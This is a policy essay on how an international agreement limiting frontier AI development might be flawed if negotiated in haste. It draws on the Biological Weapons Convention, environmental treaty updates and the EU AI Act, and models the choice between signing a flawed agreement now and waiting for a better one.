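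The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides no way to check compliance. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union greatly expanded a secret weapons programme soon after signing, and Russia admitted this in 1992. The treaty lacks inspections because the Soviet Union opposed them on its territory and American officials doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine one, not because negotiators lacked time.

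Governments first tried a voluntary correction. Since the late 1980s they have sent each other yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and outbreaks. By December 2025 a record 117 states had reported that year, according to CBW Events (2025), which publishes daily accounts of the talks. Well over a third of the parties had not.

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a binding protocol on compliance. After six and a half years they had a compromise text of 218 pages (Washington File, 2001). On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said that no changes could save it. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) reports the American objection that the protocol would put at risk the country's biological defence work, companies' secrets and international export controls. The talks stopped. Agreement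 was doubtful in any case, because several other governments were holding out for terms that Western states would not accept.

The next serious attempt started in 2022, when the parties set up a working group on seven topics, including verification. It decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August delegations had provisionally accepted 93.5% of the draft text. That figure flatters the talks, because nobody is bound by any paragraph until all of them are agreed, and the rest contained the hardest points:

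- Developing countries want to challenge refusals to export biological equipment to them, while exporters want to keep the decision to themselves.
- The United States questioned whether any verification measures should be legally binding.
- The United States also resisted letting donors that are not parties, such as the EU, pay into a fund for developing countries.
- Delegations disagreed about how far the new bodies should themselves need consensus.

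Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. On the first day of the August session, delegations declined to confirm several paragraphs that they had accepted in informal talks. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already asking privately whether a different forum would be better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

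The working group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to reach consensus that week. If they did, they would send recommendations to a review conference in 2027, including a body to assess new science and another to support cooperation between countries. The draft provides for a further working group on verification, so even a good result would leave the convention without inspections 55 years after governments signed it.

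### Which texts governments repair

Laurens and colleagues studied 371 environmental treaties from 1945 to 2015 and found that 62% had never been formally updated by an amendment or a protocol. They used event history analysis, which estimates how likely an event is at any moment, given the time since the last one, and which features are associated with a higher chance.

Poor ratification was the strongest predictor of an update. By the paper's main estimate, a treaty that a tenth of its signatories had not ratified was about 40% more likely to be updated at any given time than a fully ratified one, other things being equal. Updates were also more likely when many new states had joined, and about twice as likely when the text had a clause on amendments or additions. The paper's explanation is that states revise a treaty when they learn something they did not know when they signed, such as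 who will stay out. China and India's refusal to join the Montreal Protocol fits this explanation well.

The initial analysis showed no clear link between having a standing body of governments and updating a treaty. With extreme cases removed, or with protocols and amendments analysed separately, treaties with such a body were three to five times as likely to be updated. The treaty with the most updates, on pollution from ships, has no committee of its own, but it is hardly a counterexample because the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, does the job. Technical amendments to that treaty normally bind every party that does not object in time.

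Scientific and stakeholder committees had no such effect, which seems to conflict with the ozone case. Evidence probably helps only when somebody has the power to act on it. Russia's admission in 1992 was at least as alarming as the discovery in Iraq, but the IAEA had a board and inspectors who could respond with a new model agreement, while the biological convention had no organisation and its members needed consensus to create one.

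The study counts updates but does not measure whether they improved anything, and it covers only environmental agreements. Governments may be more likely to include an amendment clause when they already expect to revise a treaty, so the clause itself may have less effect than the figures suggest.

An amendment to the biological convention takes effect, for the parties that accept it, once a majority have accepted it. Members have still worked by consensus, because inspections would be worth little if Russia or the United States could refuse them. Parties to the ozone agreement could accept being outvoted more easily, because a few companies made most CFCs, substitutes were on the way, and losing a vote meant paying for new equipment.

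The fund could cover much of that cost for poorer countries. Money is less useful when a government fears that inspectors will steal its secrets, and the fund under discussion in Geneva would pay for cooperation and assistance, which would not ease that fear. The size of the loss also affects which method of correction is suitable. Governments can adjust numbers and dates by vote if they expect to revise them, but a new right to enter laboratories or military sites will probably always need each state's consent.

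## Flaws a rushed international AI agreement would probably contain

An international limit on AI development would depend on inspectors entering data centres and laboratories. Governments have been slow to accept such inspections in nuclear treaties and refused them in the Biological Weapons Convention. Efforts to negotiate a limit on AI were still at a very early stage in mid-2026 (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). If an accident or a war scare involving AI suddenly made governments willing to agree, officials would probably start from texts that researchers had already written, as Kingdon's account of policy windows predicts. Those texts are therefore the best available guide to what a hurried agreement would contain. Governments would probably weaken them further, so the agreement would likely have at least the same gaps.

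### What researchers have prepared

The most relevant text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. The two countries would form an executive council, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the agreement day to day.

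The draft's main rule limits how much computation can be used to train a model, that is, to set its internal numbers. This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips perform. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

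The draft also requires each party to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and move it into declared facilities within 120 days. It bans research that would make training much more efficient. As a last resort, it lets parties sabotage or bomb a project trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and leave many details to unwritten annexes.

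Two other studies cover how governments could check compliance with such rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how to locate chips, confirm that nobody is using them for a large training run, and check that a test result comes from the right model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for activities that use thousands of chips for months. One layer is inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people. A complete version of any layer could in principle verify compliance by itself.

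The table combines the two studies with estimates from the draft treaty's commentary.

| Method | What it could show | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they are | At once, given access |
| Whistleblowers, staff interviews, national intelligence | Breaches of almost any rule, if somebody talks or slips up | With little preparation |
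| Slow data links between groups of chips | That the chips can run models but cannot efficiently train a large one together | After minor changes to existing technology |
| Devices that read chips' data traffic or power use | Whether chips did the work their owner declared | After further research; perhaps two years for one type |
| Security features inside chips | A detailed record of what each chip did | Two to five years to develop, then more to fit or replace chips |
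| Tests of a model's abilities | Whether a model is dangerous | Unclear, because the science is young |

Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the chip and device layers of verification until substantial research has been done, so an agreement signed this winter would depend mostly on inspectors, informants and spies. They also point out that proving a run stayed under a limit on operations does not prove that the limit was the right one.

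### A threshold that ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above C operations, and the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run of C operations achieves what would have taken C × g^t when the treaty was signed. If g is 3, a run at the limit after two years matches one nine times larger at signing.

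*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates of this rate. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement per year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025, and another group estimated around threefold. The table also includes a slower rate, in case a research ban halved the usual pace.

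| Improvement | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold every two years | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| 2.8-fold a year | 8 | 23 | 181 |
| Threefold a year | 9 | 27 | 243 |
| Fourfold a year | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |

These rates are averages, and a single discovery can produce faster progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing required about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

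Some of the improvements also come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's published methods and each year's public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is slower than the other estimates. Their largest runs were 100,000 times smaller than the draft treaty's limit, so the result may not hold for big models. If it does, a treaty that restricted research on algorithms but ignored data would miss the larger source of progress. Scher and colleagues do cover data, because training runs that need approval may use only approved methods, including those for selecting and generating data.

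The newest evidence is about pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since 2022, measured on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

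This does not mean that thresholds now become outdated seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more computing, which a threshold would catch. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing. If so, the jump should not recur soon. But if AI is itself speeding up the research, even the fourfold row may be too low. The published data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so a government choosing a threshold in a hurry would have to guess.

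The rule on small groups of chips would also become outdated. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so Scher and colleagues think it acceptable to leave such groups unmonitored. But they note that if algorithms improve threefold a year, the size of group that inspectors need to monitor falls by two-thirds each year. Starting from 16 chips, it would fall below one chip within three years. They expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find even now, which is their main reason for wanting to restrict research as well as computing.

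The draft does let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. Under the Montreal Protocol, a large majority can outvote a government that resists a stricter limit, but under the draft either Washington or Beijing could block one. Whichever had just found a more efficient method would have the most reason to do so.

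*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post in which OpenAI's chief scientist released the data, proposes using loss as a shared measure for safety standards. A limit on loss would not become outdated the way a limit on computing would, because it measures how good the model is, however little computing went into it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that loss is a much better basis for pacing AI than computing alone, since much recent progress has come from efficiency. But a limit on loss is harder for rivals to verify. Inspectors can add up the operations in a planned run before it starts, but they can measure loss only by testing a finished or partly trained model, and must then be sure they have the right one.

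A numerical threshold in an AI treaty would become outdated as algorithms improve. Extra months of talks would not prevent this, since they would not reveal how fast algorithms will improve. But haste could easily lead to a treaty that fixes the threshold and has no working procedure for changing it.

### Gains after training

After pretraining, models go through further stages, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining loss was about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributes it to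 reasoning models such as o3.

A limit on pretraining alone would therefore shift effort to other kinds of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) lists the omission of reinforcement learning as one drawback of a limit on loss. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's argument, companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better training methods.

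The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, and it caps further training of models that existed before the treaty at 10^23 operations, a tenth of the main limit. They accept that they cannot stop people from using the 50 to 100 models that were already above the main limit in mid-2025, many of which anyone can download.

Scher and colleagues' draft is much weaker on limiting how heavily models are run. A company can often get better answers by letting a model work for longer or by running many copies together, without changing the model's internal numbers. The draft leaves most of this alone because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up work on superintelligence by themselves. That judgement is already out of date. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of discoveries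 in training methods as early as 2027. The draft does ban such research, but inspectors would have to work out which of a data centre's many running models were doing it.

A rushed agreement would probably also miss internal use. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers test powerful models for risks before deploying them widely. This would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, to write its code or design its next model. The rule could apply from the end of training instead, but companies and governments would then have to let inspectors see their most secret work.

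These gaps resemble the one in the 1963 test ban. Rule-makers know about them but leave them open because closing them would require much more intrusive inspection, and a few more months of talks would probably not change that. But a rushed text might also omit reinforcement learning, which is easy to include and which the existing draft already covers.

### Limits without working checks

A treaty can ban large training runs from its first day, but inspectors would at first know much more about where the chips are than about what they are being used for. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, and would need days or weeks to locate the large ones. Moving smaller groups of chips into declared facilities could take longer than the 120 days allowed, because the space may still need to be built. They consider starting with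 the largest sites and adding smaller ones in stages, but warn that this would give a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to distinguish permitted uses from forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements such as power consumption can do this reliably against a government determined to cheat. Re-running a sample of the declared work would be a better check, but it would require a computing centre that both sides trust, and none exists. A developer might also spread a forbidden run across several sites, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

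The draft treaty would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. This rule is consistent, but it would be very expensive in the first years, when few verification methods work, and companies would fight it. In a rushed negotiation, governments would probably drop this clause first. They would then have a ban without checks, like the biological weapons treaty of 1972, or a promise of checks later, like the Agreed Framework.

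Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, any party may request an inspection of a suspected secret site, but the executive council has to approve it by consensus. Since the council starts with only the United States and China, either could block an inspection of itself, a flaw the paper does not discuss. The Soviet Union wanted much the same veto in 1958, and the test-ban talks stalled over it. The United States and China would also collect their own intelligence, which would help, but barring a country from voting on its own inspection would help more. Another round of comments could have caught this ordinary drafting problem, though either country might well insist on the veto anyway.

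Most verification methods need years of engineering, so two more months of negotiation would do almost nothing to fix the shortage of them, but two years of research before the crisis could help a great deal. Scher and Thiergart list several projects that have to start early, including computing centres that both sides trust and secure devices that attach to existing chips. Under the attribution test, the shortage is therefore a preparation problem. The scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 did comparable work for the test ban, five years before the final talks.

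### Absent states and firms

Governments negotiating in a crisis tend to keep the group small, and those left out may have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The 1963 test ban was negotiated without France and China. Both eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere, but China did so only in 1980, and an AI agreement might not have 17 years for other countries to follow.

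The draft relies on control of the chip supply to bring other countries in. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them. Parties would get chips under supervision. Non-parties would normally get none, though they could still rent chips in member countries under monitoring. This is a stronger incentive than the test ban could offer, and only a few governments would need to enforce it. Taiwan's participation is a difficulty because China would not accept it as a separate state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA, under which it accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

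Other governments would have little say in the rules. The executive council can amend the treaty by consensus, and its amendments bind every country in the treaty. This makes corrections fast, but India, Britain or France would have to accept rules that two rival powers can rewrite without them. Scher and colleagues leave the council's membership open to negotiation, but each added member would bring another veto, so the two powers would be tempted to settle the matter between themselves and seek other countries' signatures later.

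The treaty would restrict work done by companies, which would not be parties to it. Each government would have to pass laws that bind its own firms, and the G20's experience with bank rules suggests that some would do so years late. Few enough people do this work that supervising them is possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and want inspectors to interview researchers and track where they work. Such monitoring would be unpopular, and a hurried government might accept voluntary pledges from the companies instead.

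Some gaps in oversight would be inside the member states. The draft allows lighter inspection of military and intelligence data centres, partly to make the treaty acceptable to governments, but a government would be most likely to run a secret project in those centres.

### Words without a test

The draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft presumes that any development that exceeds its numerical limits without approval is an attempt to build superintelligence. The whole treaty therefore depends on those limits, and the definition will become outdated when they do.

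The presumption is probably the best available solution, since a number is clearer than a concept such as superintelligence. The rules without a number are weaker. The research ban covers work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and a technical division decides what that means. A researcher would have to ask whether a new way of training medical models is legal. Two governments could also read the phrase differently, as the United States and North Korea did with several clauses in 1994, and accuse each other of cheating.

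Scher and colleagues concede that the definition of AI in their draft treaty may be too broad, since it could cover spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a narrow one might push researchers towards new kinds of AI that fall outside it. They leave the exact definitions of AI chips, chip-making equipment and chip factories to annexes, along with the methods for monitoring training. The draft gives no date for completing these annexes, but the 120-day deadline for registering chips starts when the treaty enters into force.

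More time would help with definitions. Engineers could agree on most hardware definitions in a few months, especially since the draft borrows a formula for measuring chips from American export controls. The boundary of forbidden research is harder to define, because governments and companies will disagree about how much useful work to give up.

### No agreed way to relax or leave

Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight sets of agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the START treaties, the biological convention and the Paris climate agreement. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job. The terms mostly cover states that want to leave early. This omission matters more than usual for AI, because many supporters of a pause want development to resume once it is safe.

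The draft treaty has the same gap. It has unlimited duration and a review conference every three years, but its articles include no conditions for lifting the limits. The accompanying paper suggests some, for example that researchers have spent years successfully solving safety problems and broadly agree on which methods work. A party may leave on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and other parties may still act against it afterwards. Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for these terms, and a great power is unlikely to agree in advance to give up its data centres.

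Finke compares possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether they have precedent. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedent, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe. Progress in safety research would be the most accurate condition, but the parties might disagree about whether it had happened.

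Finke's recommendation combines the two. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This postpones the hardest term, as the Pandemic Agreement did, but the limits would be in force while the parties negotiated.

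Any party could also leave after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke chose this period by imagining that a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips for a large training run and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would have just enough time to respond. Four months is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of the 86 agreements in the study that Finke uses for comparison. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

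The five-year term has two problems. Finke accepts that a compute limit would not stop progress completely, so a fixed threshold could mean little well before the five years were up. Finke also warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could save up improvements and use them all at once. If gw is right about OpenAI's results in 2026, they are a small-scale example of what two years of stored progress look like.

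The agreement could also expire like New START, which ended because neither government liked the other's terms. Extending the limits briefly during talks would be safer than ending them on a fixed day.

Of these flaws, the lack of terms for ending the restrictions seems the most likely to result from haste. Finke notes that researchers have concentrated on the restrictions and paid little attention to how they would end, and frightened governments would probably do the same. A few months of work before a crisis could produce several usable clauses for ending the restrictions.

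### The EU's chapter on general-purpose models

The European Union has already written rules for general-purpose AI models in a hurry. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Member states had started to draft some before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the subject became urgent only after the release. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on every maker of such models. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules and proposed codes of conduct instead.

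Negotiators settled the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in three days of talks that ended on 8 December 2023, including one session of about 22 hours. All makers of these models would have to document them and respect copyright. Those whose models posed a "systemic risk" would also have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

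The threshold of 10^25 operations soon became outdated. By the figures that Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both fell below the threshold despite being close to the frontier in 2025. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^25 operations in December 2026 achieves what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 when the negotiators agreed on the number. They had expected something like this and let the Commission place a model in the upper group even if it is below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold itself unless Parliament or the member states object. No legislature has to ratify the change and no single government can veto it, which makes this repair clause much better than the one in the draft treaty.

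The EU AI Act covers some improvements made after a model's initial training, because its count of computing operations includes fine-tuning before release. It does not count the computation used to run a model, even when that is heavy. The Act mostly applies to models on the European market, and one of its recitals exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes military and national security uses.

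Makers of the largest models have to calculate their own totals and notify the Commission, so the first check is self-reporting. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Act gave the Commission no power to fine their makers until a year later, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. A code of practice explaining how to meet the duties was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Meta refused to sign the code but must still obey the Act.

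The definitions are loose too. The EU AI Act reserves its upper group for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever somebody releases a better model, so a model that was dangerous enough to regulate one year could fall below the standard the next without becoming any safer.

The two groups were a compromise between Parliament and the three governments that wanted no binding rules. Lack of time and knowledge explains the choice of 10^25 better than disagreement does, since nobody could show that danger began there. With more time, negotiators might have found a better-supported number, but it would have become outdated just as fast, and by early 2024 the opponents of binding rules might have been stronger.

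The chapter has nevertheless kept to its timetable better than parts of the Act that were prepared for longer. The Commission first drafted the rules on high-risk uses in 2021, but in November 2025 it proposed delaying them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 because the technical standards were not ready. For AI built into products such as machinery, it proposed moving the date from August 2027 to August 2028. The proposal did not change the 10^25 threshold.

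## Signing a flawed AI agreement now or waiting for a better one

A hurried AI agreement would probably have flaws, but they are a reason to wait only if waiting is likely to bring a better agreement. The choice depends on how much good the flawed agreement would do, whether governments would fix it, and whether they would still want an agreement a few years later.

### The choice in numbers

Let a sound agreement be worth 1 and no agreement 0. A flawed agreement that nobody repairs is worth f. Three other quantities matter:

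- r is the chance that governments later make the flawed agreement sound.
- q is the chance that waiting still yields the sound one.
- c is the expected cost of a collapse, or of a false sense of security that leads people to drop other precautions.

A flawed agreement signed now becomes sound with probability r and otherwise keeps its value of f, so signing is worth f(1 − r) + r − c. Waiting is worth q, so governments should sign when f(1 − r) + r − c is greater than q.

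If f = 0.4, r = 0.2 and c = 0, signing is worth 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.52, so waiting is better only if the chance of getting the sound agreement is above 52%. If c = 0.2, signing is worth 0.32, and waiting is better if that chance is above 32%. To bring the value of signing back to 0.52, the chance of repair would have to rise from 20% to about 53%.

This version assumes that governments which wait and fail end up with nothing, but they might get a second chance to sign the flawed text. If the probability of that is s and signing now is worth V, waiting is worth q + (1 − q) × s × V. With q = 0.3 and V = 0.32, signing is slightly better if s is 0 (0.32 against 0.30), but waiting is better if s is 0.5 (0.41 against 0.32). After a shock, s is probably low because attention fades. The model also gives a sound agreement the same value in ten years as next year, which overstates the value of waiting.

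### Which quantities history informs

History provides the most evidence about r. Most of the environmental treaties that Laurens and colleagues studied were never formally updated, though some may not have needed it. Of the cases examined earlier, governments tightened the Montreal Protocol until it worked, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspections after more than 50 years. Repairs were rarest when they would have let foreigners into secret sites. Fixing verification in an AI agreement would require that kind of access, though its numerical thresholds should be easier to fix.

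The historical cases also show that f can be well above zero. The 1963 test ban cut fallout sharply, and the Agreed Framework kept North Korea from finishing two large reactors. But the test ban did nothing to slow weapons development, so its f depends on which aim we measure it against. For AI, f is a guess, because nobody knows how much of the danger a limit on training runs would remove.

The evidence on c is mixed. When the Agreed Framework collapsed, North Korea reprocessed fuel that it could have reprocessed in 1994, so the collapse mostly ended a benefit of the agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention is a better example of false security, since the Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons programme after signing.

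Nobody can observe q, because it concerns agreements that governments might have reached. The closest evidence weighs against waiting. Governments took 33 more years to agree on a complete test ban, which is still not in force, and the WHO's members have missed two deadlines for their annex on pathogens. But in both cases the governments disagreed deeply. When a flaw comes from lack of time, as the Agreed Framework's target date did, a few more months might be enough to fix it.

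### Acting fast

In one future that Scher and Thiergart sketch, states shut down a dangerous AI system and delete every copy. They treat the episode as a warning and restrict new training runs, which gives them time for safety research. Scher and Thiergart offer the scenario to show why verification would matter, not as a forecast.

Others do not want to wait for such an event. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous, so governments have to stop AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system. They add that AI that can automate much of AI research could find better algorithms fast enough to make up for limits on hardware. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International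 Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that company leaders' warnings are reason enough for urgent legal work.

Those warnings were unusually public in September 2026. Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that US lawmakers proposed a permanent ban and a new federal department to police the industry, and that technology executives urged the United Nations to act.

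The American and Chinese leaders met in Washington that same month and agreed to talk and to warn each other of incidents, but not to limit anything. Public alarm without an accident therefore led to a small step, which officials had been preparing since May. Supporters of fast action can fairly reply that speeches are a weak shock and that a real disaster would do more. If so, they cannot count on a strong agreement before the disaster, and the practical question is what governments will have ready when it happens.

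A disaster might also push governments apart. The downing of an American spy plane in May 1960 broke up a summit in Paris that month, and an AI accident for which Washington and Beijing blamed each other could wreck talks in the same way. The strongest argument against waiting comes from Scher and colleagues, who argue that it is hard to predict when the danger will arrive, so the first clear warning might come too late. But that uncertainty does not make an unverifiable ban effective.

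### Bad rules, concentrated power and lost benefits

President Trump, the most powerful sceptic, said after the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has said American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

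A limit that bound both countries would keep the American lead at its current size. But Finke puts that lead at around seven months, so China could erase it with a secret project that went undetected for less than a year. The objection is strong if inspectors cannot check the limit and much weaker if they can. In the model, the objection concerns c.

Limits would also delay or prevent some of the benefits of AI. Finke favours an agreement but assumes that governments would expect unrestricted AI development to raise economic growth substantially and for a long time. A temporary limit would only postpone most of these benefits, and people could keep using existing models, so the objection is much stronger against a limit with no agreed way to end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending their limit but leave them out of the draft treaty's articles.

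The fear of concentrated power applies mainly to proposals for a single global AI project. Finke notes that such a project would let its members slow down without rivals overtaking them, but could become powerful compared with any one state. If the limits could end only after a particular country joined the project, that country could keep them in force by staying out. An agency that inspects data centres and builds no models would have much less power, though it would see many secrets.

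Some doubts are about treaties themselves, and *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), a law review article, asks whether governments should use international law for AI at all. Bad rules can last, as the 2001 authorisation of force has, but the risk differs from clause to clause. A fixed limit on computing gets looser as algorithms improve, whereas a badly worded research ban would keep stopping harmless work until somebody changed it. A hurried agreement should therefore put an early expiry date on its research ban, even if the rest lasts longer.

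### Preparing before the shock

Finke proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they take seriously and which remedies they think promising. Their answers would probably conflict at first, but they might also show unexpected agreement. Finke also wants AI companies to turn their conditions for releasing a model into conditions for relaxing an international limit. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials appeal more to American self-interest, arguing that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and weak points.

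Preparation improves almost every quantity in the model. Tested ways of monitoring chips raise f and lower c, a drafted procedure for changing thresholds raises r, and talks between experts raise q. Governments can also prepare without first deciding whether to slow AI development.

The best objection is that preparation can become a substitute for action. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, welcomes leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but says the situation needs practical solutions. Talks may also reassure the public too early, as Kimball and Boese think the 1963 treaty did. This is a reason to be cautious about announcing talks as achievements, but not an objection to engineering work on verification, which few voters will hear about and which governments would need whenever they signed.

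### If there is little time

If very capable AI is only a few years away, governments have less time to reach a better agreement later (q is small), but they also have less time to repair a flawed one (r is small). Many people who expect such short timelines consider only q and conclude that governments should sign whatever they can get.

Suppose that each year, waiting has a 15% chance of producing the sound agreement and a flawed agreement has a 10% chance of being repaired. If governments have T years before an agreement would come too late, then q = 1 − 0.85^T and r = 1 − 0.9^T. In the table, f stays at 0.4.

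| Years left | Chance of repair (r) | Value of waiting (q) | Value of signing, c = 0 | Value of signing, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

With one or two years left, signing is better for either value of c. With five, the better choice depends on c. With ten, waiting is better for either value, though only barely when c = 0. The yearly rates are invented, but the pattern for very short periods does not depend on them. As T approaches zero, so do q and r, and signing is worthwhile only if f is greater than c. With one year left and c = 0.5, signing would be worth −0.04, which is worse than doing nothing.

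Short timelines therefore favour signing a flawed agreement only if it would do more good than harm from the start, even if it were never amended. They make a review clause less valuable and first-day inspections of the largest data centres more valuable. They also favour training inspectors over preparation that takes years, such as building security features into new chips.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

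The United States and China have moved quickly this year, though mostly on procedure:

- **May.** At a summit in Beijing, the two governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety.
- **September.** They held a first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after a state visit to Washington by China's president, Xi Jinping, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports.
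- **November.** In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That is Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
- **Mid-December.** The two leaders are due to meet for the fourth time this year, at the G20 summit in Miami.

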